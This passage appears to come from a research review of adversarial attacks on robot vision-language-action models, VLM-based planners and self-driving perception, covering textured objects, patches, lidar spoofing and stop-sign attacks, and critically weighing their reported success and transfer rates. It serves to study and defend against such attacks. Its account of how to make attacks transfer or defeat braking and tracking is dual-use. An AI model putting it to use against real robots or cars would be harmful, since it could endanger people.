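aₜ = f(R(Sₜ, θₜ), c) and Sₜ₊₁ = P(Sₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is the movement at step t. Even a simple task takes hundreds of steps. After the first wrong movement, the arm is in a place it would not otherwise have reached, so the attack has to work on pictures that it has itself changed.

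Suppose an attack shifts every movement of a robot's hand by 1 mm. If all the shifts point the same way, the hand is 10 cm off after 100 steps and misses the cup it is reaching for. If they point in random directions, the hand is typically only about 1 cm off and may still grasp the cup. Each new picture also shows the error so far, so the model can correct it unless the attack disturbs the correction too. But the training data for a model trained on successful demonstrations includes few pictures of an arm in the wrong place, so one error can lead to more.

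Most studies report the task failure rate, which counts every failed task regardless of what the arm did. Robots also fail without an attack: OpenVLA fails 45.4% of the long tasks in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used for most of the figures below. A 60% failure rate under attack on those tasks is therefore much weaker evidence of the attack's effect than it would be for a model that rarely fails.

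### Colouring the objects that the robot handles

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) put adversarial textures on the objects that a robot arm has to pick up and move. LIBERO's simulator can't pass gradients back to an object's colours, so they rendered the object in a second, differentiable renderer and inserted the result into the simulator's image. With unaltered objects, this substitution changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. During optimisation, they put the altered object back into the simulator before each new step.

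They attacked four models with full access: OpenVLA, its descendant OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its successor π0.5. These are the failure rates for the untargeted attack, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks:

| Model | Unaltered object | Random noise | Texture made from one frame | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 69.0% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 63.5% | 76.0% |
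| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 52.6% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 45.4% | 69.3% |

Random noise had little effect. Painting the objects plain red, green, yellow or blue, which Chen and colleagues tried on the first two models, also had little effect. The optimised pattern must therefore cause most of the failures.

A texture optimised on one frame already achieved between 64% and 82% of the full increase. Staying effective over hundreds of frames therefore seems less difficult than the length of the task suggests, probably because the frames show the same object from similar positions. Disrupting one decisive moment may also be enough to make the task fail. The full method puts more weight on frames where the scene changes quickly. In an example run, the weight was 0.90 during the grasp and 0.20 at the beginning and end. These numbers are probably scores from an earlier stage of the calculation,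 because the five listed weights add up to about 2, while the paper's formula makes the weights of all frames add up to 1. On OpenVLA, this weighting produced a failure rate of 88.1%, compared with 82.1% for equal weights.

In a targeted version, the attacker tried to steer the gripper towards a different goal. This raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 90.5%, but a failed task doesn't show that the arm reached that goal. The individual movements did stay close to the ones the attacker intended, by the paper's measure.

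The next comparison tested the texture against a flat patch made with an earlier method. The patch was more effective than the texture under the original conditions, causing failure in 100% of simulated trials, but its failure rate fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. The texture's failure rate stayed between about 81% and 88% when the camera angle, the object's rotation or its position varied.

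Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed objects for a real Franka Emika Panda arm with one camera, and ran each task 100 times. When the objects' positions varied, the arm failed about 67% of the time with the texture, 41% to 51% with the patch, and 50% to 57% with a patch optimised using EOT. The 67% includes any trials the arm would have failed with an ordinary object, so the differences between the rates are more informative. If each rate comes from 100 trials, chance could shift it by about 9 points in either direction, so the texture's lead over the plain patch is convincing, but its smallest lead over the EOT patch is not.

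A texture also has a practical disadvantage, since the attacker must replace or repaint the objects that the robot handles. The colour changes weren't small either, as the experiments on perturbation size used limits from 16/255 to 64/255, two to eight times the usual cap for photographs.

### Transfer within and between model families

All of this required access to the model under attack. To measure transfer, Chen and colleagues optimised textures on one model and tested them on another, again in LIBERO. The last column below is the share of otherwise successful trials that the attack ruined, calculated as

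(failure with texture − clean failure) / (100% − clean failure)

| Made on | Tested on | Clean failure | Failure with texture | Successful trials ruined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 66.7% | 65% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | 24.1% | 73.7% | 65% |
| π0 | π0.5 | 2.8% | 54.8% | 54% |
| π0.5 | π0 | 4.6% | 60.6% | 59% |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 4.6% | 39.7% | 37% |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 2.8% | 32.1% | 30% |
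| π0 | OpenVLA | 24.1% | 52.5% | 37% |
| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.7% | 40% |

Raw failure rates can overstate an attack's strength because they include failures that would have happened without it. Across groups of tasks, π0.5 failed 28% to 37% of the time with textures made on OpenVLA, and OpenVLA failed 45% to 62% of the time with textures made on π0. The highest rate came from the long tasks, where OpenVLA failed 45.4% of the time even without the texture, so the texture added only 16 points. Measured by ruined trials, attacks between OpenVLA and π0 were equally strong in both directions.

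With full access, the textures caused between 68% and 84% of otherwise successful trials to fail. The attack therefore lost roughly half its effect when moved to the other family, but it still transferred much better than most point-cloud attacks. Chen and colleagues limited the colours to one value per mesh vertex, partly to avoid overfitting to the surrogate, and this may have helped.

But the surrogate and target also shared a benchmark. Both were tested on the same objects in the same simulator and presumably learned from the same demonstrations, which would give them many of the same fragile features. An attacker facing a private robot would have to guess what its objects, cameras and training data look like. The 30% to 40% in the last four rows therefore probably overstates how well attacks would transfer to an unrelated robot.

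### A patch aimed at shared features

Lu and colleagues put a flat patch in the scene, away from the objects, and optimised it to change the image features inside OpenVLA instead of the movements it outputs. They reasoned that different VLAs represent pictures in related ways, even if their action heads have little in common. As evidence, they reported that a linear map from one model's features explained about 65% of the variation in another's. They don't say which two models this figure is for.

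If Δz is the change that the patch causes in the surrogate's features and Δg the change in the target's, their theorem states

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which the linear map can shrink a change, and ε limits how much the part that the map misses can vary. If σ is 0.5, ε is 2 and the surrogate's features move by 10, the target's must move by at least 3. If σ is 0.1, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. A small σ is quite likely here, because Lu and colleagues conclude that the models share only a low-dimensional part of their features, and a map that preserves only some directions nearly erases the others. Even a guaranteed change in features doesn't guarantee a wrong movement. The theorem makes transfer plausible, but the case for it rests on the experiments.

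The surrogate was OpenVLA, trained either on LIBERO or on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings. The paper labels the second case "physical", but the targets still ran in simulation. These are the failure rates:

| Target | No patch | Patch made with simulated data | Patch made with real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 1.8% | 94.3% | 59.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group of tasks | 3.0% | 56.5% | 38.5% |
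| π0 | 8.0% | 14.0% | 16.5% |

The patch almost completely disabled one model closely related to the surrogate but had little effect on π0. Earlier patches affected π0 even less. With one of them, π0 failed 6.5% of the time, less often than with no patch, so chance accounts for a point or two in the π0 row.

The 56.5% average in the second row combines very different results across tasks. On the long tasks, which the simulated surrogate had been trained on, the patch made the target fail 97% of the time, compared with 34% to 57% on the other groups. Four of the six earlier patches did about as well on the long tasks. Shared training data evidently matters a great deal, even between models from the same family.

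The focus on features helped the attack carry over. When Lu and colleagues removed it, the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models' failure rate under the patch made with real-world data fell from 38.5% to about 14%. Removing any one of the other main components changed the rate by no more than 2 points. Enlarging the patch from the standard 5% of the picture to 10% raised the failure rate to 79%.

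Lu and colleagues tried three tasks three times each on a real robot, and the robot failed every time. Nine failures out of nine is compatible with a true failure rate of around 72%, which is still high. But in describing these trials, they don't name the robot's model or report how often it failed without the patch, so the trials show that the attack can work on a real robot but don't measure how well it transfers. They expect real robots to be harder targets, partly because smoothing the arm's path can compensate for some wrong decisions.

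### Does the robot mistake the patch for its own arm?

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific weakness that VLAs may share. To move a robot's hand to a cup, a model has to find both the hand and the cup in the picture. Patches optimised only to cause wrong movements had often come to resemble parts of a robot arm. Fu and colleagues designed their attack to give the patch the features of an arm while also weakening the features of the real arm.

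They made their patch on OpenVLA with real-world data and tested it in LIBERO on four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. The last two generate movements differently from OpenVLA, and CronusVLA also uses several frames at a time. These are the average failure rates:

| Target | No patch | Random noise | Best earlier patch | Picture of a robot arm | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
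| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 31.9% | 40.5% | 50.1% | 99.8% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 73.5% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 9.6% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 17.8% |

The paper's main figure for transfer, a 63.68% failure rate, averages three very different results. A third of the targets were versions of the surrogate, and on CronusVLA the patch raised the failure rate by less than 10 points. Failure rates also varied within UniVLA, from 17.8% for the version trained on one group of tasks to 100% for another. When Fu and colleagues used the more resistant version as the surrogate, the patch made that version fail 63.8% of the time and the more fragile one 100%, so the attack worked better on a model it wasn't made for. A target's fragility can evidently matter more than its similarity to the surrogate, as the formula of Demontis and colleagues allows.

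Averaged over the 12 targets, an ordinary picture of a robot arm did better than every earlier attack. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that every VLA depends on recognising its arm, but in the table, the picture's advantage comes entirely from OpenVLA. On the other two model families, it was no better than the best earlier patch.

The explanation also conflicts with that of Lu and colleagues, who noticed the same resemblance to robot parts in earlier patches but blamed it for those patches' poor transfer. They say their own patch does not mimic robot parts. Wang and colleagues later examined the models' internal features and found that this patch, too, makes the model represent something like a second robot at the patch's location. Patches can apparently have this effect without looking like an arm to people, which favours Fu and colleagues' account, at least for the models examined.

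The three papers test some of the same earlier attacks, so their results can be partly checked against one another, and they disagree badly. In one case, two groups made a patch on OpenVLA with BridgeData V2, using the same version of the UADA attack. Both gave the patch 5% of the picture and tested it on the LIBERO versions of OpenVLA. Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 36%, while Lu and colleagues report 100%. The position of the patch or the length of the optimisation could explain this gap, but the gap is far larger than most of the improvements these papers claim. If Fu and colleagues tested weaker versions of the earlier attacks than they could have, the advantage of their new attack is smaller than it appears.

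Wang and colleagues' results are closer to those of Lu and colleagues. Wang's team optimised seven kinds of patch on one group of tasks, and every patch caused failure in at least 90% of trials on OpenVLA versions trained for the other groups. It therefore looks well established in simulation that attacks transfer between models fine-tuned from the same public model. Wang and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned from a public VLA on private data may inherit this weakness, even if the attacker never sees the data or the fine-tuned model.

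### Robots that follow a written plan

Some robots and driving systems use a general VLM to describe in words what to do, and separate software then converts that description into control code. An attack that disrupts the VLM's perception of the whole image is often useless against such a system. In one example from *ADVEDM* (2025), an earlier attack made the model describe a plate of fruit and a cat instead of a road, so it gave no driving decision.

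One version of the *ADVEDM* attack makes the model overlook a single object, such as a truck ahead, and the other makes it see one that isn't there, such as a pedestrian. Both try to leave the rest of the scene intact. An attack on a robot or vehicle counts as successful only if the output is a valid decision that is wrong in the intended way. When the attacker had access to the target's image encoder but not its language model, the first version succeeded in 74.5% of cases on one set of road scenes, 80.8% on another, and 68.8% on pictures of objects in front of a robot arm. The second succeeded in 71.5%, 76.3%, and 64.5%, respectively. Earlier attacks mostly succeeded in between 10% and 20% of cases.

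The paper also tests three closed commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, all since superseded. It uses four public encoders together as surrogates. The version of the attack that removes an object succeeded in 57.7% of cases. The paper reports that success rates for the two versions were about 20 and 30 percentage points lower than when the attacker had access to the encoder.

This is substantial transfer, but it is weak evidence about robots. The test used 100 ordinary photographs, and the models only had to describe them. The perturbation budget was also 16/255, twice that of the main experiments, so the drop would probably have been larger with an equal budget. Models may also omit an object when describing an unaltered photograph, which would inflate the rate unless the researchers excluded such cases. The attacks altered digital files, so an attacker would have to tamper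 with the picture between the camera and the model. The results suggest that attacks on what a VLM perceives transfer better than the universal jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues, although the two studies differ in almost every other respect too.

Attackers may also be able to avoid visual transfer. *SABER* (2026) changes the wording of the instructions and reports a 20.6% average reduction in task success across several vision-language-action models, but this approach requires influence over what people tell the robot. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the target's predicted movements to work out how to alter the image, which requires access to the model's output.

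### How limited is transfer between robots?

These results may mean that transfer is limited. The feature-based patch hardly affected π0, the arm-like patch hardly affected CronusVLA, and both worked best on models related to the surrogate. But the limits may apply only to attacks that neither exploit what robot models have in common, such as similar image encoders, nor account for the 3D shape of the objects. That would be more worrying, because attacks that do both would then transfer widely.

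The two attempts to transfer attacks from OpenVLA to π0 in LIBERO are the closest thing to a test. Lu and colleagues' patch made π0 fail 7% to 9% of the trials it would otherwise have completed, and Chen and colleagues' texture made it fail 37%. This seems to support the second reading, but Lu and colleagues designed their patch to exploit features the encoders share, and that was not enough for it to transfer well. Consistency in 3D can't be the whole explanation either, because Huang and colleagues' unrestricted mesh colours were consistent in 3D and still almost never transferred.

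Location may explain part of the difference. The patch is placed away from the objects, while the texture covers the object the robot has to grasp. Random noise on the object alone raised π0's failure rate by 6 points, about as much as the optimised patch did in the background. The remaining 29 points of the texture's effect must come from something more specific than noise, though a smooth random pattern of the same strength would have been a better comparison. Putting the feature-based patch on the object, or restricting the texture to a small area of background, would separate the effect of location from the effect of the method.

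The role of shared encoders in transfer is just as uncertain. Public VLAs commonly use encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, which would give an attacker who has never seen the target model a good surrogate for part of it. But models with similar encoders often also share a simulator and demonstrations, and sometimes all their starting weights. To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers would have to train two models on the same data with different encoders, and two more on different data with the same encoder, then compare how well attacks transfer within each pair.

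At present, the second reading is too strong. Some attacks transfer between model families, most clearly the textures of Chen and colleagues and the arm-like patch on UniVLA, so a different action head does not reliably protect a robot. But both successes come from LIBERO, and the arm-like patch largely failed on CronusVLA. It seems prudent to assume that attacks made on a public model will work on robots whose models are derived from it. These studies give no failure rate for a robot with private training data and its own cameras.

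## What do extra sensors, memory and planning do to an attack on a camera?

Unlike the robot models in the last section, which turn pictures directly into movements, most of the driving systems that researchers have attacked consist of separate stages. An error by the camera's detector has to get through all of them before the car does anything wrong. The software may combine the camera's picture with lidar or radar measurements (sensor fusion). A tracker links detections from successive frames into one object and keeps that object for a while if the detector loses it. A planner decides whether the car should slow down, and a controller works the brakes. Any of these stages can make up for the detector's error, though some can also prolong it.

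### When a second sensor helps

A printed pattern hardly changes the distances that a lidar measures, so a detector that also uses lidar may still find an object when the pattern fools the camera. Whether it does depends on how much it relies on each sensor. Suppose a detector scores an object by a weighted average of the camera's and the lidar's evidence, and reports the object if the score exceeds 0.5. Both sensors start at 0.9, and a patch cuts the camera's evidence to 0.1 but leaves the lidar's at 0.9. If the camera has a weight of 0.3, the score is 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.66, and the detector still reports the object. If the camera has a weight of 0.7, the score is 0.34 and the detector misses it.

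Real models usually merge the sensors' features inside a network, so nobody sets such a weight by hand. Ordinary training also does little to prepare a model for cases where one sensor is right and the other is wrong. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested six camera-lidar detectors and one camera-only detector, using patches computed with each model's own gradients and leaving the lidar data unchanged. One kind of patch lay on the road and was meant to hide everything near it, while the other was placed on the object it was meant to hide. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) over several object types for the road patch, and the target's average detection score for the patch on the object.

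| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
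| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch had no effect on four of the fusion models, but it had no effect on the camera-only model either, so the lidar can't be the whole reason. The two models it did affect both combine camera and lidar features in a top-down map of the scene. The patch on the object lowered the target's score in every model, by 69% to 89% in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only one, so the lidar weakened this attack only slightly. Whether a lower score leads to a missed detection depends on the threshold the car uses.

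For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians with and without a patch and used the photographs to replace the front camera's images in 30 recorded frames. With the patch, the average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. They kept the original lidar data and matched the pedestrians' positions to it, so no lidar measured the scene with the patch.

The imbalance can be even larger when the second sensor is radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five fusion models. Heavy camera blur lowered the mAP of both object detectors by about a quarter, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by about 3%. In one model that estimates distances, the blur raised the average error fivefold, and deleting the radar points raised it by less than 3%.

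A model whose performance barely drops when it loses most of its radar points can't be getting much help from them when the camera fails, even if it looks robust to radar attacks. Zhou and colleagues explain that detectors of this type commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate. If these models work that way, the radar can't recover an object that the camera has missed. The study used blur and lens distortion rather than patterns optimised against a model, so it measures how much the models rely on the camera but doesn't show how well a patch would work.

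An engineer could avoid reliance on one sensor by running a separate detector for each and reporting an object if either detector finds it. An attacker would then have to hide an object from both detectors, but could make the system report a fake object by fooling just one. If the system required both detectors to agree, the attacker would have to fool both to create a fake object, but only one to hide a real one.

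### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

Fusion can also expose an attack because the sensors' data conflict. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulated an attacker who sends laser pulses into a lidar to create false points, without interfering with the camera or knowing the model. When the attacker ignored the camera image, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time on three of the fusion models. A fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

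The camera image protected the models much less when the false points matched it. A single image shows a car's direction but not its distance, so false points placed in front of or behind a real car, on the same line of sight, still match the image. With such points, an attacker could create a false object on the line of sight to nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, in all seven detectors of the main test.

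This result may overstate the danger, because Hallyburton and colleagues count a car as attackable if at least one combination of the number of false points and their distance works. If an attacker had 60 settings and each had an independent 5% chance of working, about 95% of cars would still count as attackable. The result shows that the weakness is widespread, but an attacker with one attempt would succeed less often. In a physical test, they placed false points behind a car at distances they chose, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the spoofing device and the car moving.

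An attacker can also mislead both sensors at once by designing an object's shape. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) 3D-printed such an object and report that it remained effective when recorded by a real camera and lidar, and that the attack transferred between fusion algorithms. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) put a single adversarial object on different vehicles and hid the vehicles from camera-lidar detectors. They also found that attacks can create distant false objects when a model projects image features into 3D space. Adversarial training with a step that removes noise from the features made the models considerably more robust.

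Later work has extended these attacks. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a 2024 study used one object against camera, lidar and radar together, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) covers coordinated spoofing of cameras and lidar. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) concludes that recent lidar-only models are as vulnerable as their predecessors.

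An attacker who has only a printer can't forge lidar points, so once lidar is added, a printed attack works only if the model still relies heavily on the camera. If the model really used both sensors, the attacker would have to build a shaped object or use a laser.

### How many frames in a row?

A tracker makes the attacker's task harder in a way that a success rate per frame doesn't reveal. Suppose the tracker forgets a sign only after the detector has missed it in 10 frames running, and an attack causes a miss in each frame with probability 0.8. If the misses are independent, all ten occur with probability

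0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Real misses are correlated, because neighbouring frames show the same sign from nearly the same place in the same light. Suppose that in half of all approaches the light suits the attack and the detector misses every frame. In the other half, it misses each frame independently with probability 0.6. The average miss rate per frame is still 0.8, but the probability of missing all ten frames is now 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.50. If the detector missed either all the frames of an approach or none of them, that probability would be 0.8.

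Trackers also have a rule for accepting new objects, which can help the attacker. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo starts tracking an object after 4 detections in a row and drops it after 6 misses in a row, while a setting from a research paper allows 40. If misses are independent, as above, six given frames are all misses 26% of the time, and 40 given frames about once in 7,500. But if the car hasn't accepted the sign yet, it needs four detections in a row, and the probability of getting them in any given four frames is 0.0016. Correlation between frames raises that probability, which helps the car, because detections cluster as well as misses.

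A detector that uses several frames may fill in a real car that vanishes briefly, but it may also keep reporting a phantom car, which is what the attacker wants. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated both cases on recorded drives, with nine detectors that use lidar, including one that adds a camera and four that combine between 4 and 32 frames. Each attack period lasted 32 frames, or about three seconds. Detectors that did better on clean data tended to cope better with removed lidar points, but they also detected injected cars more often.

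Zhang and colleagues argue that models are vulnerable to injected cars because developers paste recorded objects into other training scenes to add examples, not because the models have memory. This is plausible, because a pasted car looks much like an injected one. The pattern therefore can't be taken as a clean measurement of what memory does.

### Missing the sign when it counts

A planner needs to know about a stop sign only while there is still room to brake. At speed v and deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

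d = v² / 2a

A car braking firmly at 6 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the tracker has accepted the sign before the car is that close, the car can stop in time. Later misses by the detector hardly matter, and neither do misses while the sign is still far away, if the detector recovers in time.

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on detectors would make a car run a stop sign. They reproduced or obtained altered signs from three attack methods, printed them at full size and filmed them outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign at each distance, then reproduced those miss rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and brakes. Each pattern targeted the type of detector it was tested on, so the need to transfer between detectors should mostly not have weakened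 the attacks. It may have weakened the one on Faster R-CNN, whose pattern may have been designed for a different version of that detector. The average success rate per frame ranged from 5%, for the Faster R-CNN attack, to 71%. Yet at 25, 30 and 35 mph, no altered sign made the simulated car cross the stop line under conditions where it reliably stopped for an ordinary sign.

Most of the attacks' success came at distances where it made no difference. One attack had an average success rate of 53% against the detector YOLO v3, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, which is enough for a car doing 30 mph to respond in time. Some of the success was not due to the attack. The highest average, 71.2%, was against YOLO v2, which never found an ordinary sign from beyond 20 metres. Its detection rates imply that it missed the ordinary sign about 66% of the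 time on average over the same distances, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

They then redesigned the attacks around the car. The new versions concentrate on distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector finds an ordinary sign. They also take into account how long the car sees the sign at each size. A sign of width L at distance D is again s = FL/D pixels wide, with F for the focal length. A car moving at a steady speed v with a camera that takes η frames per second therefore records

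ηFL / (v · s²)

frames for each pixel of change in width. It gets about four times as many frames per pixel of width when the sign is around 30 pixels wide as when it is around 60. Earlier attacks had treated all sizes in their range as equally common.

With both changes, the car ran the sign in an average of 72% of trials across six combinations of attack, detector and speed. The rates ranged from 10% to 100%, and the 10% rate required a further adjustment to the pattern. The detectors, tracker and brakes were unchanged.

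The earlier result of zero violations also does not hold under all conditions. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. This is probably because, by the formula, the car then needs 36 metres rather than 20 metres to stop from 35 mph. The car may sometimes have overrun an ordinary sign too, because the detector found an ordinary sign in only about half the frames at 30 to 35 metres. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sign with a pedestrian wearing a published adversarial T-shirt, the original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs and the redesigned one in 82%.

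Each combination had only ten runs, so zero violations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The simulator also dropped detections at random in each frame, treating misses as independent at any given distance. Streaks of misses or detections were therefore probably rarer than they would be on a road.

### Signs that cars remember

An attack on a commercial car usually has to transfer from another model, because carmakers don't publish theirs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that speed-limit signs made without access to the model consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Attacks did much worse in a broader test. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling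 in the United States. The paper labels the cars C1 to C4 without identifying them.

They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, using the same three attack methods as in the simulator study. They made each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gives six altered versions of each sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. The cars recognised all the ordinary signs. Each version of an altered sign had three runs, and its three runs always gave the same result:

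| Car and sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears? | Altered versions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its original paper had reported success on an unnamed vehicle. One of the two successful attacks used the method with the lowest published rate, 18.9%, and hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs.

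The middle column comes from a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the cars still behaved as if the sign were there. They evidently store a detected sign with its position and delete it only after passing it, whereas ordinary trackers drop it within about three seconds.

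An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed during the whole approach. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. If the stretches are independent, a hiding attack succeeds with probability

f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

and an attack that makes a false sign appear succeeds with probability

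1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, it hides a sign in all five about 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one about 97% of the time. For one published method, tested on six academic detectors that the attackers had not used, these formulas gave success rates of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making one appear. The tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks, not false signs, which memory should make easier to create.

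Memory explains the failures less completely than the formulas suggest. C1 resisted all six versions without such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, had it. The low test speed may also have helped the cars with memory. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, starting about 50 metres away, so each approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than 4. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would keep the sign hidden for all 22 seconds about 10% of the time, and for 4 seconds about 66% of the time.

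The study is the best evidence on commercial cars discussed here, but three runs per combination is very few. An attack that fails in all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because the runs within each combination all had the same outcome. That argument is reasonable for the 30 combinations together but weak for any single one. They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system, so it is closer to a maximum than a minimum.

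The study also measured what the car displayed, not how it drove. If an icon is missing from the dashboard, a driver may still stop the car.

### What a failed attack leaves open

When a car ignores a pattern that an attacker made on a surrogate model, we can't tell from that failure alone whether the car is robust to this kind of attack. Perhaps no pattern within the attacker's budget would fool it. Or such patterns may exist, but the attacker didn't find one using the surrogate. In that case, the car is protected only by what the attacker doesn't know.

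Earlier results show that it can be misleading to treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness. Objects with directly altered meshes almost never fooled the classifiers, but objects made with TT3D often fooled the same classifiers. In the simulated car, the original attacks failed even though they were made with full access to the detector, because their designers had ignored the braking distance. Testing only those attacks would have made the car seem safe.

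Secrecy is also weak protection for a car that anyone can rent. The 6.67% figure applies to an attacker who picks a sign, an attack and a car blindly. Someone who could first test all six versions on the same model would know which ones hide a stop sign from C2. For that attacker, it matters more that one of the five combinations of car and sign had at least one working attack. Secrecy still makes the attacker spend time and money, and a software update may stop the attack from working. But a successful attack may work on every car with the same software.

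Memory and braking distance protect a car even when the attacker knows about them, because the pattern still has to hide the sign at every distance from which the car could detect and store it. When Wang and colleagues applied their hiding formula to attacks with full access to the detector, the estimated success rates fell from 47–87% to 5–45%. Actual success rates could be higher, because the formula treats stretches of the approach as independent and nobody had designed those attacks for a car that remembers signs. None of the tests on commercial cars involved an attacker who knew the car's detection model, so the cars' robustness to such an attacker has not been measured.
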